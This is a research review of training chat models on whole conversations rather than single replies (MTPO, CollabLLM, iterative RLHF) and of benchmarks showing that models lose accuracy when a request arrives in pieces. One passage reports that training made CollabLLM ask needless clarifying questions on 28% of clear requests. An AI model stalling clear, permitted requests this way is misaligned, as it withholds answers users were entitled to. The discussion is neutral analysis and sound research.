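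Both methods in the last row use judgements of whole conversations, so the gap between them reflects how each algorithm uses those judgements. On the Bradley-Terry scale, where a one-point lead means winning 73% of the time, moving from single-turn to multi-turn RLHF added 0.2 points in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger one. Moving from multi-turn RLHF to MTPO-τ added another 0.9 and 1.8 points, respectively. So the way MTPO-τ uses the judgements accounts for most of its lead over single-turn RLHF in the smaller model and about half in the larger one.

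### Why labels from finished conversations still lost

For the single-turn-value baseline, Shani and colleagues used a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, whose choices correlated with Gemini Ultra's. Multi-turn RLHF beat the RLHF version of this baseline in 59% of comparisons and the version trained on Gemini's predicted labels in 60%. In direct comparisons between the two baselines, the one trained on continued conversations won 48.5%. Labels based on what happened next were therefore no more useful than Gemini's predictions.

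This seems to count against the idea that single-turn training fails because raters can't see ahead. Shani and colleagues suggest two other causes. First, the labels describe what happens when the original model continues the conversation, so they become outdated as the policy changes. Second, the labels compare only replies that share a history, so they don't show how conversations with that history compare with others. Covariate shift may also contribute. The multi-turn methods generate new conversations with the current policy at every step. If the single-turn versions trained on a fixed set of histories, as is usual, part of their poorer performance comes from this shift.

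The same experiment included self-play versions of the single-turn baselines, and their results show how an algorithm's effect depends on the labels. The table gives the share of comparisons in which Flan-T5 XL preferred the self-play version to the RLHF version trained with the same kind of label.

| Kind of label | Self-play version preferred |
|---|---|
| Predicted effect of a reply | 37% |
| Comparison after continuing from each reply | 43% |
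| Comparison of whole conversations (MTPO-τ) | 59% |

Self-play improved the teacher with conversation-level labels but made it worse with reply-level ones. Shani and colleagues think it got worse because the reply-level preference models were inaccurate and optimizing for them through self-play moved the teacher further from the original model.

Another test of MTPO used a task with a known reward, in which a car dealer tries to sell at the highest price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the true price reached an average score of 58.4. MTPO reached about the same score, 58.6, using a preference model trained only on comparisons, while RLHF with a reward model trained on comparisons reached 53.2. The task had no single-turn baseline, so these results don't show whether conversation-level feedback helps. The reward also measures the seller's success rather than how well the conversation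 serves the customer.

### Simulating the next few turns

In a ten-turn lesson, one judgement has to cover ten replies, and a good reply gets blamed if the teacher spoils the lesson later. Wu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by branching. For each candidate reply, they simulate several continuations and average the results. Their Multiturn-aware Reward for reply m at turn j is

MR(m | h, g) = the average of R*(h, m, f | g) over simulated continuations f

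where h is the conversation up to the user's latest message, g is the user's goal, and f contains the later turns. This is a Q-value, and R* combines the three parts listed earlier:

R* = S(final answer, reference answer) − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

S measures task success, using BLEU for documents, accuracy for maths, and the share of programs that pass their tests for code. The middle term is the capped length penalty, and λ sets how steep it is.

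Suppose three continuations of a reply use 1,000, 1,400 and 1,200 tokens. With λ at 0.0005 per token, the penalties are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The first and third continuations solve the problem and score 1 each, while the second doesn't and scores 0. Adding engagement scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 and subtracting the penalties gives rewards of 1.3, −0.1 and 1.1. The reward for the reply is their average, about 0.77.

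Wu and colleagues used three continuations per reply and looked at most two turns ahead, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The simulated user knew the goal but was told to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and minimize effort. The assistant could therefore learn about the goal by asking questions, which was not possible with Gao and colleagues' simulated user because it had no goal. Because of the two-turn limit, a reply whose benefits appear only after five more turns gets no credit for them unless the first two turns show signs of progress.

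The length penalty also stops growing once it reaches its cap, which for code and maths was at 2,000 tokens (λ = 0.0005). In maths, the base model wrote 3,400 tokens per conversation and the trained model 2,370, both above the cap. The model could therefore learn to be brief from the early turns, when the transcript was still short, but near the end, writing less no longer reduced the penalty.

For the offline training data, GPT-4o wrote several candidate replies at each turn, and the team ranked them by Multiturn-aware Reward. The team used the best replies as examples to imitate and pairs of better and worse replies as preferences for DPO. In the online version, Llama-3.1-8B then wrote its own replies and received rewards for them.

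The table shows results with simulated users. CollabLLM here is the version trained with online DPO, and the prompted model is the original model with instructions to ask questions.

| Measure | Base model | Prompted model | CollabLLM | Change from prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | +5% |
| Documents: tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 | −8% |
| Documents: engagement | 46 | 62 | 92 | +48% |
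| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% | +18% |
| Code: tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 | −13% |
| Code: engagement | 22 | 34 | 52 | +54% |
| Maths: accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% | +32% |
| Maths: tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 | −18% |
| Maths: engagement | 44 | 46 | 60 | +30% |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% across the three tasks, but the absolute gains were 1.8, 2 and 4 points, from a low level. After training, 87% of the coding conversations still ended in code that failed. On the maths test, 33 of 200 problems were solved instead of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. However, all three tasks improved and the conversations became shorter, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

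The engagement figures look more impressive than they should. One language model judged engagement during training and another judged it in the test, using a rubric that gives top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". The model was rewarded for seeming interactive, so its higher engagement scores are mostly evidence that training worked. Wu and colleagues also report a 36.4% engagement gain in maths, but they calculated it against the base model. The rest of the table uses the prompted model as the baseline, which scored slightly higher, and against that the gain is 30%.

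### Does looking ahead cause the improvement?

None of this isolates the value of looking ahead, because neither comparison model had any of the extra training. For that, Wu and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time, on the document task. They trained with six different rewards:

- a language model's rating of the reply's immediate helpfulness
- immediate task success alone
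- immediate task success plus the length and engagement terms
- the full reward after at most one, two or three further simulated turns

Rewards that included later turns did better on BLEU, length and engagement than immediate rewards. The third and fourth items give the cleanest comparison because they use the same formula and differ only in the number of simulated turns. The gain from looking ahead therefore doesn't come merely from a bonus for engagement or brevity. Longer windows generally gave better results, and the team chose two turns to balance performance against computation. However, the ablation covers only documents, where BLEU is a poor measure of quality, and it used the same kind of simulator for both the look-ahead and the test.

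Training also changed the model's behavior outside the training task. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding conversations on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions about short passages.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 96% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 72% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification far more often when questions were ambiguous, but it also failed to answer directly on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10% for the base model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common ambiguous questions are and how bad an unnecessary clarifying question is. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, CollabLLM does better once about a third of questions are ambiguous. If only one in ten is ambiguous, the base model makes fewer mistakes.

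### Predicting the outcome instead of simulating it

Simulating three continuations for every candidate reply is expensive, and it requires a believable simulated user. Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, train a model to predict the Q-value instead. They then use this prediction as the reward in ordinary single-turn RLHF. Each round has four steps:

1. Release the current model and log complete conversations, with their outcomes.
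2. Label every reply with the reward that followed it in that conversation.
3. Train a reward model to predict these labels from the transcript and the reply.
4. Train the chat model to write single replies that this reward model scores highly, then release it and start again.

Suppose a four-reply conversation ends in success, worth 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.95. The last reply gets a label of 1, and the earlier ones, going backward, get 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. Even a bad reply gets a high label if the conversation succeeds. But across thousands of conversations, bad replies lead to fewer successes, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

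The fourth step uses GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several replies to the same prompt and makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. GRPO itself has no term for later turns, so all information about them comes from the reward.

Choosing replies with higher Q-values under the old policy improves the whole conversation on average. If the new policy writes only the first reply and the old policy writes the rest, the old policy's Q-value for that first reply is, by definition, the expected result. So if the new policy's first reply has a higher Q-value on average, the conversation goes better on average. The same argument applies if the new policy also writes the second reply, and it can be repeated to the end of the conversation. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's replies have at least as high an expected Q-value as the old policy's in every state, its conversations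 are at least as good from every starting point.

The argument needs accurate Q-values. If each prediction can be off by up to ε in either direction, the order of two replies is certain only when their true values differ by more than 2ε. In the boiler example at even odds, asking is worth 0.1 more than drafting, so errors of just over 0.05 in opposite directions could reverse their order. The reward model also has to be accurate for the new policy's replies, even though it was trained on the old policy's conversations, so coverage matters here as it does for REFUEL.

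One round of training is often not enough. When the boiler model ignores the user's answer about tone, asking has a Q-value of 0.6 and drafting 0.7, as calculated earlier. At turn two, after the user has answered, a draft in the tone she wants has a value of 0.8 and a draft in the other tone has 0.4. The first round teaches the model to use the answer, but also makes it less likely to ask. Asking gets its proper value of 0.8 only in the second batch, which comes from the improved model. If the first round stopped the model from asking at all, later batches would contain no questions to show that asking had become useful.

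Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the model's behavior during data collection, for instance by giving it random personas with different tones and reply lengths. The conversations would then come from a different policy than the one whose Q-values they want, and their simple method leaves out the statistical correction this requires.

The practical evidence is newer than the theory. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, supported the method with proofs and described tests on live traffic as still under way. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, the version for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, adds simulated conversations modelled on sales. In the latest version, two language models negotiate in six settings, and Jiang and colleagues report that their method outperforms both single-turn and multi-turn baselines over several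 rounds. Negotiation suits the method because a program can read the terms of the deal. Helping someone write a speech has no outcome that a program can read so easily, so a human or a model would again have to judge the result to set the final reward.

### Does the reward matter more than the optimizer?

The reduction shows that an ordinary single-turn optimizer can handle a multi-turn problem if the reward accounts for later turns. In this sense, the content of the reward matters more than the choice of optimizer, because more optimization can't make up for a reward that ignores those turns.

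The choice of optimizer also seems to affect the results. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM with both PPO and online DPO, using the same reward. PPO scored higher on documents (38.5 against 36.8) and code (14.0% against 13.0%), but lower on maths (13.0% against 16.5%). These differences are about as large as CollabLLM's gains over the prompted model, though the maths difference amounts to only seven problems.

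The single-turn-value baseline in Education Dialogue also closely resembles the method from Jiang and colleagues, because it ran single-turn RLHF on labels from finished conversations. It performed worse than multi-turn RLHF. Shani and colleagues suggest that this was because the labels were outdated. If so, collecting new conversations and refitting the reward after each round should close much of the gap. This could plausibly reconcile the two papers, but nobody has tested it on Education Dialogue.

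Newer methods also use rewards called multi-turn, but these rewards measure very different things. Of the two 2026 methods described earlier, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* estimates what follows from each question, while *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* only averages the scores of separate replies.

### When outcomes are rare

A conversation has many replies but only one outcome, so conversation-level rewards are scarce. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) shows how much this can matter even in a two-turn task, where an agent had to call a search tool and then answer a question. When the algorithm gave each turn its own credit, the agent learned to call the tool successfully every time and gave more exactly correct answers than agents trained with one reward for the whole attempt. Training was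 also more stable. Unlike a search call, though, a clarifying question isn't easy to check on its own.

Some outcomes are known only after weeks, such as whether a pupil passes an exam or a customer renews a subscription. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) divides the learning between two levels. A lower-level policy chooses the replies and learns from plentiful immediate feedback. An upper-level policy chooses between versions of the lower-level policy and learns from the rare long-term outcomes. The versions can differ in how they generate text or in how they weigh several kinds of immediate feedback. A chat model could, for example, have a setting for how readily it asks questions, and long-term results would be used only to choose that setting.

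Training can require far fewer long-term outcomes when immediate feedback already teaches most of what the model needs. The number required grows with the distance between the starting policy and the best long-term policy. Rastogi and colleagues construct a case with 50 parameters, 49 of which are learned from immediate feedback, and find that training then takes about 98% fewer long-term examples than it would from scratch. This figure follows almost directly from the setup, since only one parameter in 50 remains to be learned. It also excludes the immediate feedback, which they treat as easy to obtain.

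They report that the method works on three tasks, including conversational ones. But their framework draws each situation independently of the model's earlier choices, and they only conjecture that it extends to cases where those choices affect later situations. Within this framework, the method could learn that a certain group of users does better with a model that asks more questions, but not that a question is useful at a particular turn because of the reply it will get.

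### Which comparisons change only the reward?

Most of the main results above come from comparisons that changed several things at once. Multi-turn RLHF may use different conversation histories from its single-turn baseline, and CollabLLM was compared with models that had no extra training at all. The table lists the comparisons in which researchers kept the model and training method the same and varied how much of the later conversation the reward or labels covered.

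| Study | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, old histories | From the last reply's score to the finished conversation's score | Win rate up 1.1 points with DPO, 2.7 with REBEL and 5.9 with RLOO |
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | From single-turn to double-turn labels on the same questions | F1 up 4.4 to 5.6 points |
| Liang and colleagues | From judging before the outcome to judging after it | Average utility up from −0.71 to 0.18 with PPO |
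| Wu and colleagues, ablation | From no further turns to between one and three | Better text match, length and engagement on documents |
| Shani and colleagues, single-turn baselines | From a predicted effect to a comparison of finished conversations | No gain (48.5% preferred) |

Four of the five results favor rewards that take in more of the conversation. The largest effect, in the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, came partly from revealing facts that a better-informed rater could have checked immediately. The result from Gao and colleagues is less stable than it appears in the table, because the same change made the model much worse on one dataset when the user's messages were fixed in advance.

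The exception may have arisen because Gemini was explicitly told to predict how the lesson would continue, and lessons are fairly predictable. A teacher who brushes off a student's question, for example, will probably keep doing so. In the other studies, the short-sighted label came from a person or system that judged the reply as it stood. If a rater can predict the rest of a conversation, seeing it adds little.

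## Do deployed chat models behave short-sightedly?

Users can't inspect the reward used to train a chat model, but they can notice replies that cause them problems later. A short-sighted model would answer before it had enough information and would rarely ask a question first. It would also keep building on its early guesses after the user had contradicted them, so the user would have to find and fix the resulting errors. A model could do all of this for reasons other than its reward, so we can't identify the cause from the behavior alone.

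Researchers have mostly looked for short-sighted behavior by giving models a request in pieces. Models usually do worse on these than on the same request given all at once. The drop is smaller for some models from 2026 than for older ones, but it hasn't disappeared. The evidence on how often models ask questions is older, and there is little evidence from real conversations.

### A request in five pieces

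The test comes from *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in May 2025. The team takes a question from an existing benchmark and splits it into pieces, or "shards", that each add one fact. An example in the 2025 version is a maths problem about a boy named Jay. Slightly reworded, the pieces are:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
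2. His opponent is his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always states the overall goal, and the user reveals at most one piece per turn. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and Jay needs five hours. An answer after the first message could only be a guess. A model that answers after the fourth message will probably say three hours, which is reasonable given what it knows. This becomes a problem only if the model sticks to that answer after the fifth message.

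Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* makes the code public, so other teams can rerun the test on newer models.

### Results from 2026

The newest results date from September 2026. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 627 requests from the six kinds of task in the original test. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost, on average, when the requests came in pieces.

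| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-4o was also tested in the original study, where it lost about 28 points on the same six tasks. In Li and colleagues' study it lost 19, even though they graded more strictly by counting only the final answer. The setup can evidently matter as much as the choice of model, so figures from different studies aren't directly comparable. Within Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests but didn't have the smallest loss.

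*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) tested nine models in conversations where users not only added details but sometimes changed an earlier detail or switched to a related task. By the end of every conversation, the user wanted exactly what the original benchmark question asked for, so a program could check the last answer. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of event happened twice.

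| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole request at once | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Adds details later | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Changes details | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Switches task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Does all three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 performed well when the user explicitly changed her mind. Its score fell by two to four points on three tasks and rose by four on programming. Differences of this size could easily be chance, since each score is based on only 50 to 200 questions. So the model generally seems to follow the new instruction once the user has replaced the old one. Switching tasks hurt its performance more in maths and database queries.

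Adding details lowered the search score by 19 points, which is too much to be explained by chance alone. But GPT-5.5 did better in search when the user did all three things than when she only added details, so the 46% may be unusually low. The users also mostly followed a fixed script, so a model that asked a question wouldn't have got an answer, and asking couldn't have raised its score.

Laban's team had already retested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), performance fell by 33%, compared with 39% in the original study, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than six points because the baselines seem to differ. The original study got 39% by comparing requests given in pieces with the original requests, whereas The Decoder describes the new baseline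 as a single prompt containing all the pieces. Against that baseline, the original loss would be about 36%.

No published retest seems to include the flagship models of October 2026, and neither the July nor the September study tested an Anthropic model.

### The original experiment

Laban and colleagues prepared 90 to 120 requests for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software (API calls), captioning tables, summarising about twenty documents, and solving school maths problems. They tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran every request ten times in each condition. The more than 200,000 simulated conversations cost about $5,000.

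GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see all the pieces of the request and chose the one that best fitted the conversation, so it could answer if the model being tested asked how fast Jay makes snowballs. The model got no hint that more information was coming. A conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user ran out of pieces, and it was scored on the model's best answer. With five pieces, the model had up to five attempts, compared with one when it received the complete request.

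Rewording a request can also make it harder or lose information. To check for this, the team put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The table shows the models' average scores in each condition.

| Task | Original request | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| API calls | 90 | 89 | 51 |
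| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

When one message contained all the pieces, models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The rewording lowered the scores of small models more than those of large models.

The widely quoted 39% is a relative drop; in absolute terms, the scores in the table fall by about 26 points. For each model and task, Laban and colleagues divided the score when the request was given one piece per turn by the score with the original request, then averaged the results. This method gives a low-scoring task such as summaries the same weight as maths.

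Multiple turns alone don't cause the loss. In a seventh task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time, and did no worse than when they received the whole document at once. New sentences hardly change how to translate the earlier ones, so the parts of the task are nearly independent, like the requests of the user who asks for the capital of Peru and then a synonym of "happy". In the snowball problem, by contrast, the last fact changes the whole answer.

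When the pieces of a request depend on one another, splitting it over two turns is enough to hurt performance. In a test of 31 complex requests, each divided into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o's score in a bad run fell from 81 to 38 when the requests came in just two pieces.

### Good runs and bad runs

A model that attempts ten requests ten times each can score 60% in two very different ways. It might solve six of the requests every time and the other four never, in which case it can't do those four. Or it might solve each request in six of its ten attempts, in which case it can do all of them, but not reliably.

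Laban and colleagues separate these cases with two measures. A model's aptitude is its 90th-percentile score on a request, roughly its result in a good run. Its unreliability is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. The figures below are averages over the 15 models.

| | Original request | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Good run (90th percentile) | 76 | 65 |
| Bad run (10th percentile) | 53 | 15 |
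| Unreliability | 24 | 50 |

When requests came in pieces instead of all at once, aptitude fell by about 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. The best models had been much more dependable than the weak ones with complete requests, but they lost that advantage.

The loss of reliability is less of a separate finding than these measures make it seem. Four of the six tasks score answers only as right or wrong. If a model solves a request in six attempts out of ten, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th percentile score is 0, so it counts as having perfect aptitude and the worst possible reliability. A fall in the average from near 100 to 60 must therefore raise unreliability, unless the failures are concentrated in a few requests that the model can never solve. The experiment found that the failures were spread across requests.

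If a conversation has gone badly, the same model may well succeed in a new one. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it so far, then paste the result into a new chat.

### Answering too early

In most of the tasks, the models usually attempted an answer in the first turn. The test required this for captions and summaries, but for database queries and API calls the models could ask a question or wait for more information. In one database task, the user first asks for large stores and only later explains that a large store is one with more products than average. A model that writes the query immediately has to guess what "large" means.

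Laban and colleagues compared early and late first attempts in maths and Python, where the timing varied enough to do so. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and it rose steadily the later that attempt came, reaching 64.4 in the last fifth. Every model scored higher when it first answered late than when it first answered in the first fifth.

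This comparison probably exaggerates the harm of answering early, because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the team measured timing against the turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth, however early it came. Models may also answer sooner on certain kinds of request. A cleaner experiment would copy a conversation at a given point, make the model answer in one copy and ask a question in the other, and compare the results.

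### Holding on to earlier answers

Early answers also seem to affect later ones. As conversations went on, the models' programs, queries, captions and summaries grew longer, and the final attempts were 20 to 300% longer than answers to complete requests. Even the correct programs were 27% longer when the request had come in pieces (850 characters instead of 668). Laban and colleagues call this "answer bloat" and think the models keep parts of earlier attempts that were based on wrong assumptions.

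One way to test this is to remind the model of the whole request. In one version of the experiment, the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn. In another, the user listed all the pieces in one extra message at the end and told the model its previous answers were wrong. These are the average scores on four tasks.

| How the model receives the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
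| All pieces at once, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, GPT-4o eventually received the complete list in a single message, as it did in the first row. It still scored 14 points lower, even though it got credit for any correct answer it gave before that message. So something in the earlier conversation lowered its score.

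Li and colleagues also tested whether the model's earlier guesses caused most of the loss. They replayed 2,973 conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. If the guesses were the main cause, scores should have recovered. They rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, a gain of about a seventh of the average gap between complete and piecemeal requests.

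The average effect was small, but it varied widely by task and model. Removing the earlier replies raised scores on API calls by 22 points and lowered them on Python functions by 13, presumably because earlier code is often worth keeping. Four of the models improved, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points. In a smaller sample, replacing the replies with equally long filler had almost the same effect as removing them, so the length of the history wasn't the explanation.

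The two experiments are reasonably consistent, since a model can struggle both because its earlier answers interfere and because the facts it needs are scattered over many messages. Earlier answers clearly hurt performance on API calls, but a model writing code would usually do worse if it ignored its earlier work.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That share probably overstates how often a single bad reply ruins a conversation. The team had picked conversations that went badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have improved by luck. When they ran the most influential replacement three times in each of 60 conversations, it had the same effect (helping, hurting or making no difference) all three times in only 72% of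 them.

### Simple fixes that didn't work

Laban and colleagues tried the obvious remedies on models from 2024 and 2025:

- **A hint in the instructions.** They told GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Python improved by about 7 points, but API calls got 6 points worse.
- **Less randomness.** Chat models normally choose their words partly at random. Turning this off cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete requests from 17.8 to 2.8. With requests in pieces it fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and was still 29.7 when the simulated user was also as predictable as possible. One different word in an early reply can change everything that follows.
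- **More reasoning.** Two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%, about as much as the others. Their replies were also about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

Reminders also improved results in later tests, but not to the single-message level. Tack and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75% when it got an accurate summary of the user's current wishes at every turn, compared with 80% on the single-message version.

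Extra training looks more promising. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to match their own single-message answers, and describes the failure on incomplete requests as "largely closeable". *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy losses of up to 65% on such requests. They trained a model to keep a short running memory of the conversation instead of rereading all of it. The training used only school maths problems, but the improvement carried over to harder maths and to questions about long texts. Both results suggest that the loss isn't inevitable in conversation.

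### Do models ask when they should?

People constantly check that they understand each other by asking what someone meant, repeating an instruction back or saying "I see". Linguists call this grounding, and researchers have studied it in chat models at least since *Grounding Gaps* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2023). *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that language models do far less of it than people and tend to carry on as if both sides already understood each other.

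Failing to ask a clarifying question is a fault only when the request is unclear, so the number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of short-sightedness. In the 2025 ambiguity test by Wu and colleagues, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but it also failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

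These numbers mix two things: how well a model can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, and how ready it is to ask. Signal detection theory separates them with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of ambiguous questions it asks about) − z(share of clear questions it asks about)

Here z converts a share to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that asks equally often in both cases has a d′ of 0. If we count every failure to answer a clear question directly as a needless question, GPT-4o has a d′ of 0.71, CollabLLM 0.66 and CollabLLM's base model 0.29.

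So GPT-4o could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones about as well as CollabLLM could, but it asked for clarification less often because its threshold for asking was higher. CollabLLM's training seems to have made its base model better at spotting ambiguity and much more likely to ask, and the second change also led to the extra needless questions. A lower threshold might have been enough for GPT-4o, although hinting that it could ask for clarification did little for its results in the test by Laban and colleagues.

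These findings cover only one 2024 model and questions about short passages. The 2026 retests report how well newer models finish a task, but not how often they ask a question when they should.

*Is That Clear?* also points out that a user who has just answered a sensible question may feel understood and then check the model's reply less carefully, even though it can still be wrong. A question that improves the reply a little but makes the user much less watchful could leave her worse off.

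### Evidence from real conversations

Laban and colleagues think their test underestimates the problem because simulated users always provide every piece in the end, while real users forget things, change their minds or give up. But the test could also overestimate the problem, because real users can tell the model directly that it has misunderstood them, which the simulated user rarely did. GPT-5.5 handled explicit changes well, so a real user who objects to a wrong guess might get a better result than a simulated one who simply mentions the next fact.

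Logs of real use support the premise that deployed chat models behave short-sightedly. Herlihy and colleagues (2024), cited by Laban and colleagues, found that people often leave out information the model needs. GPT-4 tended to answer such requests directly instead of asking for the missing information. However, GPT-4 came out in 2023, and there seem to be no comparable log studies of models from 2026.

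Logs can show that a model didn't ask a clarifying question, but it is harder to tell from them whether it should have. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) classifies messages by their role in building understanding. In one example, a user asks for a story and then asks for it to be longer. The paper classifies the second request as a follow-up that moves the conversation forward. It could just as well be a repair, if the user wanted a long story from the start and the model never asked. But if she decided she wanted more only after enjoying the short version, a question about length would have wasted her time. The log would be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to ask users what they had wanted at the start.

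## How much of that behaviour comes from the reward?

A model that drafts the boiler letter without asking about the tone may do so because raters preferred drafts to questions. But it may also have learned this from example answers that rarely contained a question, or have guessed that most tenants want a firm letter. If the revision is poor, the model may have kept too much of its first draft or overlooked something the user wrote two messages earlier. The transcript would look the same in each case. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of the training or the conversation and see whether the behaviour changes.

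Outsiders can rarely change a model's training, and companies keep most of their recipes private. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), most model releases, including Llama 3, lack intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Developers also often interleave the training stages, so it is hard to tell which stage produced a behavior.

Developers have disclosed little about training on whole conversations. *TurnWise*, a paper by researchers at Ai2, which develops Olmo 3, contains one of the more direct statements. It describes open training recipes as mostly single-turn and says developers add multi-turn data without systematically considering how it affects conversation. Researchers at Meta and Amazon have published methods for training on full conversations, but this doesn't mean either company uses them in its products.

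### Rewriting the conversation as one request

Models may fail on requests given in pieces because they misjudge what the user means, not because they can't do the task. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, make this case by splitting the chance of a good answer into two parts:

P(answer | conversation) = the sum over possible intents of P(answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

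Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time once it has the right interpretation, but reaches that interpretation in 60% of conversations. If we ignore lucky answers to the wrong question, it succeeds in 54% of conversations. Better problem-solving alone could raise this to at most 60%.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues put a second model, called a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request and sends only that to the assistant. It follows a short list of rules, which another model extracted by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. The table shows average scores for Python functions, database queries, API calls and maths.

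| Model | Complete request | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on complete requests, but the four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. Other ways of handling the history helped GPT-4o-mini much less. Summarizing the conversation raised its score only to 54.7, and a memory system that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5. Simple forgetting therefore seems to explain little of the loss.

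However, the mediator does more than clarify what the user means. The assistant sees only the rewritten request, which leaves out its own earlier guesses and puts the scattered facts in one place. Under the published example rules, the mediator collects every number and relationship the user gave, ignores the assistant's replies, and finishes with the original question. This is closer to reorganising the conversation than to working out a hidden intention.

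Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because the user leaves out information that no model can recover. This is true after the first message of the snowball problem, but by the last message the user has supplied everything. The mediator could rebuild the request only because the facts were there.

Their explanation is largely compatible with the reward explanation. They describe early guessing as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and often penalizes evasive replies. If so, the reward leads the model to guess, and the guess is wrong because of the mismatch in intent.

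### Earlier guesses and scattered facts

The September 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much of the mediator's gain comes just from removing the assistant's old guesses. They replaced the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" on the same four kinds of task. This rescued 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed and spoiled 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded. The success rate rose 5.6 points, from 69% to 75%, while the mediator raised it by 20 to 24 points. The two studies mostly used different models, but the difference is large enough to suggest that gathering the user's facts matters more than deleting the assistant's text.

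The reward can lead a model to guess early and then build on a wrong draft, which it would avoid by waiting. If early guesses caused most of the harm, replacing the first few replies should help the most. But when Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, the benefit was only weakly related to how early the reply came (a correlation of −0.14). On average, 32% of the replacements in a conversation helped, 11% hurt and the rest made no difference.

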